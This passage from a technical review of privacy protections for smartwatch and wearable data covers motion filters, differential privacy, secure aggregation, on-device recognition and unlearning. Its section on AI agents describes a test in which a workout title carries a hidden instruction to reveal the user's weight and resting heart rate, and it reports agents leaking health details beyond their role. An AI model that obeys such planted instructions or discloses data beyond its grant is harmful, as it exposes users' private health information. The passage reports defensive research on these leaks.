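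The other motion filters have not clearly passed this test. DySan's adversarial model keeps learning from filtered data during training, and the eight classifiers tried afterwards provide a broader check, but Boutet and colleagues do not state whether they trained those classifiers on raw or filtered recordings. Chathoth and colleagues do not report retraining a classifier on PrivCLIP's output, and Gn and colleagues do not report doing so for CFD-HAR. An attacker might learn to distinguish PrivCLIP's artificial readings from real ones, and so find out when the wearer was hiding something. PrivCLIP substitutes the most similar grey-list activity, so its choice could also hint at the activity it replaced.

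*MIRAGE* (2026) evaluated its filter more strictly, by training new networks on the filtered data. It used skeleton data, which record the positions of a person's joints, so its percentages may not apply to watches. A new network identified people with 43.4% accuracy from the filtered data, compared with 75.4% from raw data and 69.4% from the output of an earlier filter. Another network, with longer training focused on identification, reached 49.3%. Newly trained networks recognised 83.9% of actions, down from 89.1%. Methods that replace the person's whole body shape with someone else's cut identification to as little as 12.2%, but action recognition then fell to 55.4%. *MIRAGE* describes its effect as a reduction in leakage, not anonymisation.

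These failures occur because it is hard to find a filter that removes every trace of gender from a complicated signal. The trade-off theorem does not explain them. Men and women did the same activities in the datasets used for DySan, so hiding gender need not make activity recognition any less accurate.

### Overlearning and facts missing from the list

A network can learn to recognise things it was not trained to recognise, which Song and Shmatikov (2019) call overlearning in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. They studied photographs, text and health records, not movement data. Their results matter most for systems in which a device sends the numbers an encoder produces from the signal instead of the signal itself.

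One network learned to classify the gender of faces. An attacker could infer race from the network's internal values with 62.2% accuracy, compared with 42.5% for always guessing the most common group. Training the network against an opposing model that predicted race lowered the attacker's accuracy to 53.3%.

The attacker could then recover most of the loss by "de-censoring". The attacker trains a separate network to recognise race, without any filter, and uses its internal numbers as examples of unfiltered data. A small third network learns to convert the filtered numbers into that form. This raised accuracy on race to 59.4%. The filter had removed 8.9 points of the original 19.7-point advantage over guessing, and de-censoring restored 6.1 of them.

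Earlier research reported much stronger protection from the same kind of filter. Song and Shmatikov explain that those researchers tested it with logistic regression, a much simpler attack model than the network used in training. Putting more weight on privacy did not reliably improve protection, and in two datasets it made the private fact easier to infer.

Filtering worked in some cases. A different method, which limits the total information that the numbers retain, almost stopped an attacker from identifying which of 365 scene types a photograph showed. The attacker's accuracy fell from 31.0% to 2.3%, compared with 1.4% for guessing, and de-censoring raised it only to 3.1%. Accuracy on the useful task, distinguishing indoor from outdoor scenes, fell by less than two percentage points. But in a face-recognition trial, the same method reduced accuracy on the useful task from 77.3% to 29.6%.

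All the filters that Song and Shmatikov examined need a list of facts to hide and training examples labelled with those facts. To test what happens without such examples, they trained gender classifiers on faces of only one race. An attacker could still use these networks to infer the race of new faces with 61% to 62% accuracy, almost the same as before. The networks had learned general features of faces that also distinguished races absent from the training data.

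Motion filters also depend on a list of attributes to hide. DySan's training contains no term for Parkinson's disease, so the filter is not trained to remove signs of it, and the limit on distortion may help preserve them. Boutet and colleagues tried adding opponents for several attributes at once, but the available datasets were too small for more than preliminary results. Even a listed attribute may be exposed if the filter leaves the wearer's walking pattern intact, because an attacker who can match that pattern to a named person may be able to look up their gender elsewhere.

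### Releasing less data

A device can also send less data instead of disguising it. *Privacy and transparency in learning systems for healthcare* (Jourdan, 2021) describes a system intended to make users harder to identify, in which the phone calculates selected features from the signal and uploads only those. Boutet and colleagues adapted the idea to hide gender. On MobiAct, this limited gender inference, but activity accuracy was only 32%, and steps could no longer be counted from the uploaded features.

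Making data slightly coarser may do little to protect privacy. Nair, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Data Degradation on Motion Re-Identification*, tried adding noise to virtual-reality motion data and reducing the data's frame rate, precision and number of dimensions. They call the outcome a negative result that shows how hard such data are to anonymise. In the US survey data, 20-minute activity totals still helped to identify people. Daily totals made people much harder to identify, but can still give clues about the wearer's health.

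A device can release the least data by recognising the activity itself and sending the app only the label it needs, such as "walking". Hajihassani and colleagues chose not to do this because existing apps expect sensor data and run their own models on it. Developers would have to change their apps to accept labels instead. Sending only labels removes details of the wearer's gait, but a long series of labels and times still records their daily routine.

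### Answers for AI agents

People increasingly ask AI agents, language models that can use other software, about their sleep and exercise. The agent usually receives the whole record or can fetch any part of it. In *AskWearables*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built a broker that gives the agent a computed answer instead of the record. A separate language model turns the question into a structured query without seeing any stored data. Ordinary code then checks the query against a grant, which specifies the agent's purpose, the measurements it may ask about, how far back it may look and how much detail it may receive.

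The broker can release data at four levels of detail: a yes/no answer, a rough comparison with the person's usual range, actual values, and raw samples. It uses the lowest level that can answer the type of query, unless the grant allows only a lower one. For example, it could report to a scheduling assistant that the user slept less than usual without revealing how long they slept.

The privacy tests used artificial records and four situations. In one, the user asked the agent for a message to their manager that cited their sleep data as the reason to move a meeting. In another, a workout title contained a hidden instruction to reveal the user's weight and resting heart rate. The researchers counted a leak when the agent disclosed specified details beyond its role. They compared the broker with two common arrangements, using six open-weight models, which anyone can download, and three frontier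 models: Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon.

| What the agent could access | Leaks, open-weight models | Leaks, frontier models | Leaks, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole record, in its prompt | 164 of 240 runs | 1 of 60 | 165 of 300 (55%) |
| Tools that fetch any data | 70 of 240 runs | 1 of 60 | 71 of 300 (24%) |
| AskWearables | 1 of 240 runs | 0 of 60 | 1 of 300 (0.3%) |

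The open-weight models account for almost the entire difference. The frontier models rarely leaked under any arrangement, so these tests showed no privacy benefit for their users in what the agent wrote. The broker still reduced the health data that the agent's provider received, to a median of 934 characters per question, compared with 11,630 when the agent got the whole record. With tools that could fetch any data, the median was lower, at 666 characters, but the agent could have requested much more.

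The only leak with AskWearables was a message saying that the user had slept "about 5 hours", a figure the model had made up. In all four situations the broker withheld every detail that counted as a leak, so a real leak could happen only if the broker failed. The tests therefore show that the restrictions worked, but they don't show that an agent will handle permitted data discreetly. Two later versions of the broker had four and three apparent leaks in 300 runs. Kodathala and colleagues read each one and found that none followed a release of data outside the grant.

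Some of the leaks under the other arrangements were also fairly harmless. In two of the four situations, users were asking about their own data. Answering them exceeded the agent's assigned role but might not have hurt anyone. These two situations produced 92 of the 165 leaks with the whole record.

### What repeated questions could reveal

Each privacy run tested one request, whereas a real agent might ask questions every day for years. Even yes/no answers can together reveal an exact figure. Suppose a grant forbids releasing how long someone slept last night but lets an agent ask whether they slept less than a given time. If the duration is known to be between 4 and 12 hours, the agent can first ask about 8 hours, then about 6 or 10, and keep halving the range. Nine permitted answers are enough to find the duration to the minute, because $2^9 = 512$ and the range contains 480 minutes.

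AskWearables can limit how many answers an agent receives in a day, but Kodathala and colleagues did not test this limit or try to reconstruct a record from many answers. A daily limit would slow the agent but might not stop it, because the agent could query the same night's sleep data over several days. The limit also applies to each agent separately, so two companies could combine the answers their agents received.

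A rough answer can still reveal the sensitive fact. Kodathala and colleagues point out that a temperature described only as above the usual range can hint at an illness or a phase of the menstrual cycle. A series of such answers could show how long the illness lasted or when the cycle repeats, even if the agent never received a measurement.

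## Trials of noise, secure aggregation and on-device processing

Federated training keeps recordings on the device, and some researchers treat that as sufficient protection. Vincent, Jarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving ECG-HRV Emotion Classification for Mood Swing Detection using Federated Learning*, trained a mood classifier on heartbeat timings across six Raspberry Pi computers. It was about as accurate as a model trained on pooled data, and they call it privacy-preserving because the raw signals stayed on the devices. Li and colleagues applied a stricter standard in their survey, counting a study as addressing privacy only if it used a defence such as differential privacy or secure aggregation, or tested its own system against attacks.

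### How differentially private training works

Differentially private training limits how much one person or record can change the model, by clipping each update and adding noise. To clip an update $\Delta$, the device calculates its length $\lVert\Delta\rVert$, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the length exceeds a limit $C$, the device shrinks the update to fit:

$$\bar\Delta = \frac{\Delta}{\max(1,\ \lVert\Delta\rVert / C)}$$

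With $C=1$, the update (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). The wearer's update can then shift the sum of all updates by a distance of at most 1, however unusual their movements were.

The server adds up the clipped updates from $m$ clients, adds random noise to every entry, and divides by $m$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{m}\bar\Delta_k + \mathcal N(0,\ z^2C^2 I)\right)$$

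The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $zC$. A larger $z$ gives a smaller epsilon, which means stronger privacy, but disturbs the model more.

Each round releases more information, so developers have to calculate epsilon for all of training. Adding up the values for the separate rounds greatly overstates the loss of privacy. If every client joins every round, $T$ rounds with noise level $z$ reveal as much as one round with noise level $z/\sqrt{T}$. So 100 rounds at $z=10$ reveal as much as one round at $z=1$, which gives an epsilon of about 4.4 when $\delta$ is $10^{-5}$, while adding up the rounds would give about 45. Picking clients at random each round lowers epsilon further for outsiders, but not for a server that has a list of who took part.

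If a device clips its whole update, the differential privacy guarantee covers everything that client contributed, which for a watch normally means one person's data. Many systems instead clip the gradient from each window separately, so their epsilon applies to a single window rather than to all of a person's data.

### Why small studies exaggerate the cost

If the server adds the noise, it sees every update first, so the noise protects wearers from other clients and from outsiders who obtain the model, but not from the server. If each device adds noise before sending its update, the server learns less, but each device must add enough to hide its own update. As a compromise, each device can add a small share of the noise while secure aggregation hides the individual updates, so the server sees only a sum with enough noise in it.

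The table shows the typical noise in each weight after averaging, as a multiple of $zC$.

| Who adds the noise | Protects against the server | 30 clients | 10,000 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server | No | 0.033 | 0.0001 |
| Each device, enough to hide its own update | Yes | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Each device, a small share, with secure aggregation | Yes, if enough devices add their share | 0.033 | 0.0001 |

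The noise affects every weight, so its total length can be large even though these numbers are small. In a network with 100,000 weights, with $z=1$ and $C=1$, the server's noise has a total length of about 10.5 when 30 clients take part. The average of their clipped updates has a length of at most 1, so the noise is at least ten times as long. With 10,000 clients, the noise has a length of only 0.03. Experiments on 10 to 60 people therefore greatly overstate how much accuracy a company would lose by adding this noise if it could use thousands of watches in every round.

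Researchers can't reproduce this benefit by dividing a small dataset among more artificial clients. *Federated Learning Architecture* (2026) tested 3, 5 and 10 clients, and accuracy fell and epsilon rose as the number of clients increased. The best-protected case, with three clients, had 81.85% accuracy and a per-sample epsilon of 0.34. Epsilon was also higher for smaller datasets, because each sample has more influence on the model.

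### What noise has cost in experiments

Halder, Sen and Palit (2025) tested noise in *GraMFedDHAR*, using data from 30 people doing seven physiotherapy exercises. With accelerometers on the wrist and thigh, federated training reached 99.1% accuracy without noise, 96.4% at an epsilon of 2, and 92.8% at an epsilon of 0.5. The training and test windows came from the same people, so accuracy might be lower for someone new. A network that linked similar windows to each other beat an ordinary network by 7% to 13% with noise, and by at most 2% without it.

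Halder and colleagues say that their method protects each user. That would make these losses remarkably small, because noise strong enough to hide one person among 30 should normally overwhelm the updates. The clients also trained on many batches of 32 windows, and an epsilon for a whole person has to count all of them. The reported epsilons may therefore apply to something smaller than a person, such as a single window.

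Accuracy losses were much larger in a test on images. *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared several private methods at an epsilon of 4, with noise added before the updates reached the server. With 20 clients, the standard method cut accuracy on handwritten characters from 72.8% to 35.1%. A newer method, PPSGD, kept it at 71.2%, but reduced accuracy on small colour photographs from 70.0% to 52.2%.

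In tests on powerful graphics cards, the private methods also needed roughly seven to ten times as much computation per round as ordinary federated averaging. *Privacy-Preserving Edge Federated Learning for Intelligent Mobile-Health Systems* (2024) identifies the limited computing resources of mobile-health and wearable devices as a main obstacle to private training.

Noise can also affect some groups more than others. In *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2025), a model for detecting hypertension became less accurate as epsilon fell, and its scores dropped further for people without the condition than for people with it, a difference that a single accuracy figure would not show. The study cites US government guidance that treats an epsilon of 1 or less as strong privacy. Few wearable experiments have clearly protected all of a person's data at that level.

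### How secure aggregation hides each update

Secure aggregation hides each update with random masks that cancel when the server sums the updates. Suppose watches A, B and C want to send the numbers 5, 2 and 4. Each pair of watches secretly agrees on a random number, which the first watch adds and the second subtracts. A and B choose 30, A and C choose 12, and B and C choose 50. All calculations wrap around at 100, as hours do on a clock, so C's masked number, 4 − 12 − 50 = −58, becomes 42.

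| Watch | True value | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +30, +12 | 47 |
| B | 2 | −30, +50 | 22 |
| C | 4 | −12, −50 | 42 |
| Sum | 11 | 0 | 111, which wraps around to 11 |

The server gets the correct sum, but it can't infer watch A's 5 from the 47 it receives, because with other random masks A could equally well have sent any number from 0 to 99. Real systems mask every weight in the model this way. They also need a way to remove leftover masks if a watch loses its connection halfway through.

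Secure aggregation doesn't make the model less accurate, because the masks cancel exactly. But the server still gets the sum of the updates, and everyone who receives the finished model can still study it. If that model reveals who was in its training data, secure aggregation doesn't prevent the leak.

The sum can also reveal what a group was doing. The bias gradients in each update depend on how many windows show each activity, so the summed gradients depend on the group's totals. A server that estimated these totals might learn that some wearers had episodes of freezing of gait, but not which wearers. If every window in a round showed sitting, though, the server would know that every client had been sitting.

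Protection also depends on the size of the group. If B and C shared their values with the server, it could subtract them from the sum and recover A's. A group of one, which can occur in laboratory studies, has no protection. *Federated Learning in Offline and Online EMG Decoding* (Malcolm, Uribe and Yamagami, 2025) tested federated training with forearm sensors that read muscle signals. Participants trained the model one after another, so each sum would have contained only one person's update.

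### Working out one client's data from many sums

A server can work out one participant's value by comparing sums from different rounds. Suppose A, B and C keep sending 5, 2 and 4, but only two of them take part at a time. The server obtains sums of 7 for A and B, 9 for A and C, and 6 for B and C. Adding the first two sums and subtracting the third gives 10, which is twice A's value.

Real updates change from round to round, so the server can only estimate each client's typical contribution. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023) introduced a method for this, PROLIN, in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*. The server follows the normal procedure, so clients can't detect the attack. It needs a list of who took part in each round, which it normally has, and data similar to the clients' own.

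In PROLIN, the server creates example updates from its own data, with and without a certain property, such as the presence of a particular record in the training data. From these, it learns a formula that reduces an update to one or a few numbers that indicate the property. The formula is linear, so applying it to a sum of updates gives the same result as applying it to each update and adding the results. The server can therefore apply the formula to the sums it has received and then estimate each client's share. This is more accurate than reconstructing every weight of every update, because errors in thousands of weights can accumulate.

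Kerkouche and colleagues used the method to identify clients whose data included a chosen record and clients who were sabotaging training. They conclude that secure aggregation gives "very limited privacy guarantees in practice". In their example with images of handwritten digits, the telltale numbers were easiest to distinguish early in training, when updates are large.

They did not test movement data, but the method could in principle detect other properties, such as whether a wearer's data includes a symptom. It works best when there are more rounds than clients. A study of 30 patients could easily run more than 30 rounds, whereas a company that trains on a million watches for 1,000 rounds would have only 1,000 sums from which to estimate a million contributions. Small groups are therefore more vulnerable to this method, and they also lose the most accuracy from noise. Keeping the same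 clients together in every round would prevent the server from separating their contributions, but watches are not always charged and connected at the same time.

### Defences without a formal guarantee

Because noise can greatly reduce accuracy, researchers have looked for other ways to limit what updates reveal. One is to keep part of the model on each device, which *Privacy Assessment of Federated Learning using Private Personalized Layers* (2021) tested on activity recognition. Each client sent updates for only some of the network's layers and kept the others, which adapted to the wearer. This was more accurate than ordinary federated learning and reduced both attribute inference and membership inference. It was also more accurate and more private than adding noise on the device.

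Other defences change what the model learns. Common remedies for overfitting, such as dropout, gave wearers little protection in tests by Chen and colleagues. PASTEL, a defence by Elhattab, Bouchenak and Boscher, adds a privacy term to the usual loss, so that training reduces membership leakage as well as errors (Bouchenak, 2026, in *Trustworthy Distributed AI and Machine Learning*). It also measures how much each layer leaks. DINAR (2024), a related system from the same group, protects the layers that leak the most.

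The LIRIS page *Fatima El Hattab* lists PASTEL in a journal on mobile and wearable computing, but the results Bouchenak presents come from images and shopping records. Differential privacy sets a limit on leakage that holds against every attack, but neither PASTEL's design nor these results establish one.

HyperFL++, a defence by Guo, Huang and colleagues, aims to prevent gradient inversion. Each client has a hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights of another network. It takes a private list of numbers as input and produces the layers that extract features from the client's data. The client shares only the hypernetwork's weights and keeps the private list and the final classifier on the device.

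The researchers used a well-known attack to reconstruct 50 images from each of two datasets, with one image per update. They scored each reconstruction's similarity to its original on a scale where 1 means identical. The accuracies are for 20 clients.

| Images | Similarity, ordinary training | Similarity, HyperFL++ | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, HyperFL++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 0.89 | 0.23 | 72.8% | 78.2% |
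| Small colour photographs | 0.64 | 0.28 | 70.0% | 71.8% |

HyperFL++ blocked this attack about as well as noise did, without the loss of accuracy. Part of the gain probably comes from giving each client its own classifier, which suits clients whose data differ. With 100 clients, accuracy on the photographs fell from 76.2% to 74.8%.

Guo and colleagues argue that reconstruction is impractical because the attacker would also have to guess the private parts of the model. But the updates still depend on the data. If the hypernetwork's last layer has biases, raising one raises the corresponding generated weight by the same amount, so the two have the same gradient. HyperFL++ compresses the hypernetwork and clients train for several steps, which should obscure this gradient. An attack designed to recover it would be a stricter test than the existing one.

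These experiments did not test HyperFL++ on sensor data. Keeping the classifier private would stop a server from directly applying the attacks that count activities from the last layer's gradients, but the shared updates might still contain traces of the labels. Labels might also leak from *LATTEO* (2025), which disguises gradients and combines them in secure hardware. It reports reducing the similarity of reconstructed data by 85%, but this doesn't show whether an attacker could still recognise the activity.

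Attackers have also become better at using information from the whole of training. In *An Efficient Gradient-Based Inference Attack for Federated Learning*, Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez (2025) infer membership from how the last layer's gradients change over many rounds. A defence that hides membership in a single round may therefore fail over a hundred rounds.

Average results can hide which people are most at risk. *FinP* finds that people with unusual behaviour are more exposed to attacks that trace training data to a client, and proposes a defence that spreads the risk more evenly. Among wearable users, those more exposed might include people with a limp or a tremor, who may also be harmed most by a leak.

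Personalised weights can identify someone. Malcolm and colleagues showed that an attacker could recover a participant's identity from just the 128 stored weights of a muscle-signal decoder, without any of the raw signals. A company that keeps personal layers private during training would lose much of the privacy benefit if it backed them up to its servers.

### Keeping different sensors apart

Sometimes even one person's data can't be combined, for example because different companies own the sensors. In *Privacy in Multimodal Federated Human Activity Recognition*, Iacob, Gusmão and colleagues (2023) measured how much such separation hurts a model's performance. They used recordings of six people doing six activities in two rooms. Radio receivers, rather than watches, detected movement from its effect on Wi-Fi signals. They trained on five people and tested on the sixth.

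The clients were first individual people, then each combination of person and room, and finally each combination of person, room and type of sensor data. The table shows the accuracy of three networks.

| How the data were divided | Vision transformer | ResNet34 | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 83% | 89% | 87% |
| By person | 81% | 84% | 85% |
| By person and room | 78% | 84% | 80% |
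| By person, room and sensor data | 64% | 47% | 55% |

Separating people and rooms lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points, and separating the sensor data as well increased the drop to between 19 and 42 points. Iacob and colleagues then trained an extra model for each type of sensor data alongside the shared one. Combining these extra models raised accuracy to 76% and reduced the drop to between 7 and 13 points.

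The exact figures are uncertain because the data came from only six people. A watch might be affected less, because it can combine its own motion and pulse readings before training. The effect would matter more if a watch from one company and a phone from another had to train separately. Separation only controls who can pool the recordings, and each client still sends updates, which need their own protection.

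### Recognising activities on the watch

Training on a device and recognising activities on a device protect different data. A company that trained a model with federated learning but ran it on a server would still have to collect everyone's sensor readings to recognise their activities. It could instead train a model on volunteers' pooled recordings and install it on watches, which could then recognise activities without sending any readings.

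In *WatchHAR*, Yeon, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained an activity-recognition system on public datasets and ran it entirely on an Apple Watch Series 7. A small network checks three-second windows of motion data and turns on the microphone only when it detects an activity. A larger network then identifies the activity from one second of motion and sound. Detection takes 9.3 milliseconds and identification takes 11.8, so the system can run in real time.

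WatchHAR averaged 92.3% accuracy across four settings, including kitchens and bathrooms, when tested on people it hadn't trained on. The data covered 26 activities by 20 people. An earlier system scored 92.2% but took almost five times as long to process each window of data on the same watch. Recognising everyday activities on the watch therefore need not reduce accuracy.

On-device processing doesn't protect the people whose recordings trained the model. Installing the model on every watch could even expose them more, because anyone who extracts it can run membership tests on its weights. Personalising the model means including some of the wearer's own data in training. When Yeon and colleagues tested this with existing recordings from a second dataset, accuracy rose from 90.4% to 93.8%. They suggest that future systems could personalise the model on the watch itself.

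Microphones add a further risk because they record speech. *AnomaSense* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) is designed to record as little sound as possible. The microphone stays off until the wrist moves in a way likely to make a noise, then records for at most one second. The system deletes part of that recording before passing on the rest.

They tested this on 15 people doing 20 activities that are hard to tell apart by movement, such as hammering different materials. Accuracy was 79.0% with motion alone and 96.9% with one second of sound added. Deleting 90% of the sound in one continuous block lowered accuracy to 86.3%. Deleting 90% at scattered points lowered it only to 94.3%, but in a small test with four speakers, speech was much easier to recognise than after continuous deletion.

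Sound would help less with a more ordinary mix of activities. The study was also a simulation, in which the microphone recorded continuously and the researchers later discarded the audio AnomaSense would not have captured. About 14% of the simulated microphone activations did not match a sound event, and the system missed about a quarter of sound events. Wang and Zhang note that one second of audio can still contain a word or two. These fragments leave the watch if the recogniser runs on another device.

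### What activity labels still reveal

Even a watch that does all its processing locally may upload the results. In *Sensor Privacy as a Spectrum*, Paul, Bovero and colleagues (2026) tested how much an observer could learn from very simple outputs. In one case, the device reported only whether a motion measurement was above a threshold, and the observer tried to work out which of seven activities the person was doing.

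The observer can make at most two different guesses from a single yes/no answer, one for each answer. If all seven activities are equally common, the best possible accuracy is therefore 2/7, or about 29%. Paul and colleagues measured 30% to 35% when they shuffled the windows, which is possible when some activities are more common than others.

Leaving the yes-or-no answers in their original order raised accuracy to between 55% and 65%. Walking produces a regular rhythm of changes, while sitting produces long stretches of the same answer, so the sequence reveals much more than the individual answers do. With the raw motion signals, accuracy was between 70% and 99%, depending on the dataset and sensors. Reducing the output to yes or no clearly lowered accuracy, but it didn't hide the activity.

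Uploaded activity labels reveal more, because the observer doesn't have to guess the activity. WatchHAR can recognise activities such as washing dishes and brushing hair. Even if the model was trained with differential privacy, a timestamped log of these labels could show when someone gets up, whether they are awake at night, and how their routine changes during an illness.

The watch can reveal less by uploading only what a service needs, such as total minutes of exercise per week, which leaves out the order and times of the activities. But some medical uses require some of this sensitive information. For example, a doctor would need the times to tell whether a patient's walking gets worse in the evening.

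## Evidence on deleting data and its influence on trained models

Deletion generally becomes harder to carry out and to check as data become further removed from the original record. Suppose a woman who has worn a smartwatch for two years asks its manufacturer to delete everything it holds about her. The company has her recordings, backups of them, health scores calculated from them, and an activity-recognition model trained partly on them. It has also sent copies to a research partner.

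### From the recording to the derived scores

People in the European Union can ask a company to delete their data under the right to erasure in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The European Data Protection Board's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists six grounds for a request, including that the person has withdrawn consent, that the company no longer needs the data, and that it processed the data unlawfully. There are also five exceptions. One that matters especially for wearables lets an organisation keep data for scientific research if deleting the data would seriously impair the research.

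The company can easily delete the main record, which it stores under her account. She can see that the recordings have disappeared from her app but can't check the company's servers, though a regulator can investigate.

Deleting data from backups is less straightforward. In 2025, 32 data protection authorities examined how organisations handle deletion, drawing on answers from 764 organisations. Half of the responding authorities raised concerns about backups. Many organisations had no specific procedure for them, and some simply waited for a newer backup to overwrite the old one. The EDPB accepts that altering a backup is not always advisable, but the organisation should then record deletion requests and apply them again if it restores the backup. A company can also encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and destroy that key on request, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable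 at once, as long as no copy of the key survives.

Some organisations remove names instead of deleting the data. The authorities found cases where organisations had only partially masked the data or replaced names with codes, which does not satisfy the GDPR's deletion requirements. Removing names is not enough for movement recordings, because a walking pattern can itself identify the wearer.

The company normally has to tell its research partner about the deletion. It can ask for written confirmation, but it usually can't search the partner's computers, and it can't notify a thief or a later buyer it doesn't know about.

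A company can easily delete the data it has derived from a user's recordings if it has kept that data linked to her account. This includes scores, such as her estimated age or risk of heart disease, and the lists of numbers that an encoder produced from the recordings. Both are easy to overlook, and they can reveal much of the same health information after the recordings are gone. Deleting a score doesn't reverse a decision that an insurer has already based on it.

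### Retraining without one person's data

Deleting her recordings leaves the weights of the trained model unchanged. Unlearning means changing the model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been used. Let $D$ be the training data, $D_f$ the part to forget, $A$ the training procedure and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if

$$U(A(D),\,D_f) \;\overset{d}{=}\; A(D \setminus D_f)$$

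The symbol means that both sides have the same probability distribution. Their weights can still differ, because random choices during training mean that two runs on the same data rarely end with identical weights.

The simplest exact way to remove the influence of a person's data is to train a new model from scratch without it. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes this as too slow and expensive for most real systems, but it is feasible for smaller models. The public versions of two wearable encoders took about 3 and 45 GPU hours to train, so a company could retrain models of that size every month and handle that month's deletion requests together. Retraining an encoder built on data from five million people would cost far more.

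Splitting the training data in advance can reduce the retraining needed to delete a person's data. *On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE* (Chakrabarti and Baranwal, 2026) describes the best-known version of this method, SISA. Suppose a company divides 1,000 people into ten equal parts, trains a separate model on each part, and lets the ten models vote on the activity. When the woman asks for deletion, the company discards the model trained on her part and trains a new one on the other 99 people. Because the other nine models never used her data, this removes its influence exactly, with about a tenth of the computation needed to retrain all ten.

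Much of the saving disappears when several people ask at once. If the company assigned people to parts at random, $k$ requests affect $10(1-0.9^k)$ parts on average:

| Requests handled together | Parts to retrain, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 8.8 |
| 50 | 9.9 |

All of a person's windows also have to go into the same part. If the company scattered them at random, even an hour of data would almost certainly reach all ten parts, and a single deletion request would require retraining all ten models. Each model learns from only a tenth of the people, which can make it less accurate, and the watch has to run ten models instead of one. Voting is also unsuitable for encoders, because the same position in two encoders' lists of numbers can mean different things.

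### Adjusting the existing model

Approximate methods change the existing weights without retraining. One method takes training steps in reverse, replacing $w$ with $w+\eta g$ to increase the model's error on the data to forget. Another estimates where the weights would have ended up without those data:

$$w' = w + H^{-1}g$$

Here $g$ is the gradient on the deleted data, and $H$ describes how the gradient on the remaining data changes as the weights change.

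In a simple example, a model has a single weight, the average step length of three people whose steps measure 60, 65 and 85 centimetres. Training minimises half the sum of the squared differences between the weight and each step length, which gives 70. To remove the third person, the company calculates the gradient of that person's loss, $g = 70-85 = -15$. The second derivative of the remaining loss, $H$, is 2 because each remaining person contributes 1. The new weight is $70 - 15/2 = 62.5$, exactly the average of 60 and 65.

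The method is exact here because the error is a quadratic function. In a neural network, the formula gives only an estimate, and Chakrabarti and Baranwal note that approximate methods can leave traces that a membership test may detect. For simpler models, such as logistic regression, researchers can prove how close the result is to full retraining. Wearable researchers often use logistic regression to predict an illness from an encoder's output. A company could therefore remove someone's diagnosis from the regression model with a formal guarantee, but that person's recordings would still influence the encoder.

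Methods for removing the influence of a person's data from a trained model usually need that data, so a company has to run them before it deletes the recordings. The company can also train the model with differential privacy that covers all of a person's recordings together, which leaves less influence to remove.

### A test on federated activity recognition

Federated training makes exact unlearning harder because the server has no recordings to retrain on. All the remaining clients would have to train again, and some may have replaced their watches or left. Some methods have the server store each client's past updates so that it can remove their effect. But stored updates can reveal activities, and with secure aggregation the server cannot read individual updates.

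Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Unlearning for Human Activity Recognition*, tested a method that runs on the device of the person making the request. It removes some of that person's data, not all of it. The device adjusts the shared model to reduce

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{forget}}\,\|\,P_{\text{unused}}\big) + (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{remaining}}$$

The first term measures how much the model's predictions on the data to forget differ from its predictions on data it never trained on (either windows the client had held back or random noise). The second term is the model's error on the client's remaining data. The table gives the main results, which use $\lambda = 0.7$, for one client in each of two datasets.

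| Model | HAR70+, accuracy on deleted data | HAR70+, time | HARTH, accuracy on deleted data | HARTH, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | – | 76% | – |
| Retrained without the data | 97% | 264 s | 45% | 1,224 s |
| Unlearned, using held-back windows | 97% | 0.15 s | 59% | 0.24 s |
| Unlearned, using noise | 99% | 0.09 s | 86% | 0.20 s |

Unlearning was thousands of times faster than retraining, and accuracy on the client's remaining data stayed at 95% or higher. But a good method should match the retrained model, and on HARTH neither version did. The version that used noise recognised the deleted data better than the original model had, when it should have done worse.

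On HAR70+, even the model retrained without the deleted windows recognised 97% of them, because it had learned the same activities from other people. High accuracy on someone's data therefore does not show that the model was trained on that data. For the same reason, exact unlearning would not stop the company from recognising the woman's activities, or inferring her health, if it received new recordings from her.

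Chen and colleagues used a membership inference attack to check whether the model had forgotten the deleted data. The attack's accuracy fell towards its level on the retrained model, which they took as a sign of success. But they describe testing whether the attack could tell the deleted data from unused data, and the unlearning method had just trained the model to respond to both in the same way. The attack was also trained on the original model's predictions, and one trained on the unlearned model's predictions might have done better.

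### Why a failed membership test is not proof

A membership test can fail to detect a person's data because the test is weak. In the EEG experiments, an attack that missed more than nine in ten single records identified every person once it combined each person's records. A test may also wrongly flag someone after exact retraining without her data, because she walks like people who are still in the training data.

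Chakrabarti and Baranwal propose ERASE, a method that alters a model's inputs so that the model stops recognising a chosen category, such as one breed of cat, while its weights stay the same. They call this "functional forgetting" and present it as a way to hide the effect of data without retraining. Testing the outputs might not reveal that effect, but anyone with the weights could run the model on unaltered inputs.

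A stronger test would compare many unlearned models with many models retrained without the person's data. Individual models would not have to match. *TraceHiding* (2025), which studies unlearning for location data, allows for differences between an unlearned model and a retrained one. For exact unlearning methods, the training process provides better evidence. An auditor could check that the person's data were missing from the retraining run, or repeat the run.

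Unlearning also changes only the copy of the model it is applied to. Older copies may remain on watches that haven't installed the update, with companies that licensed the model, or with anyone who downloaded published weights. Models fine-tuned from an older copy may also keep traces of the deleted data.

Deletion can even expose the deleted person's data if someone has an older copy of the model. In the step-length example, someone who knows that the average was 70 for three people and is now 62.5 for two can calculate $3\times70-2\times62.5=85$, the deleted person's exact step length. An attacker who compared neural networks from before and after a deletion would get a much less certain answer, but might still learn what changed.

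### US orders to destroy models

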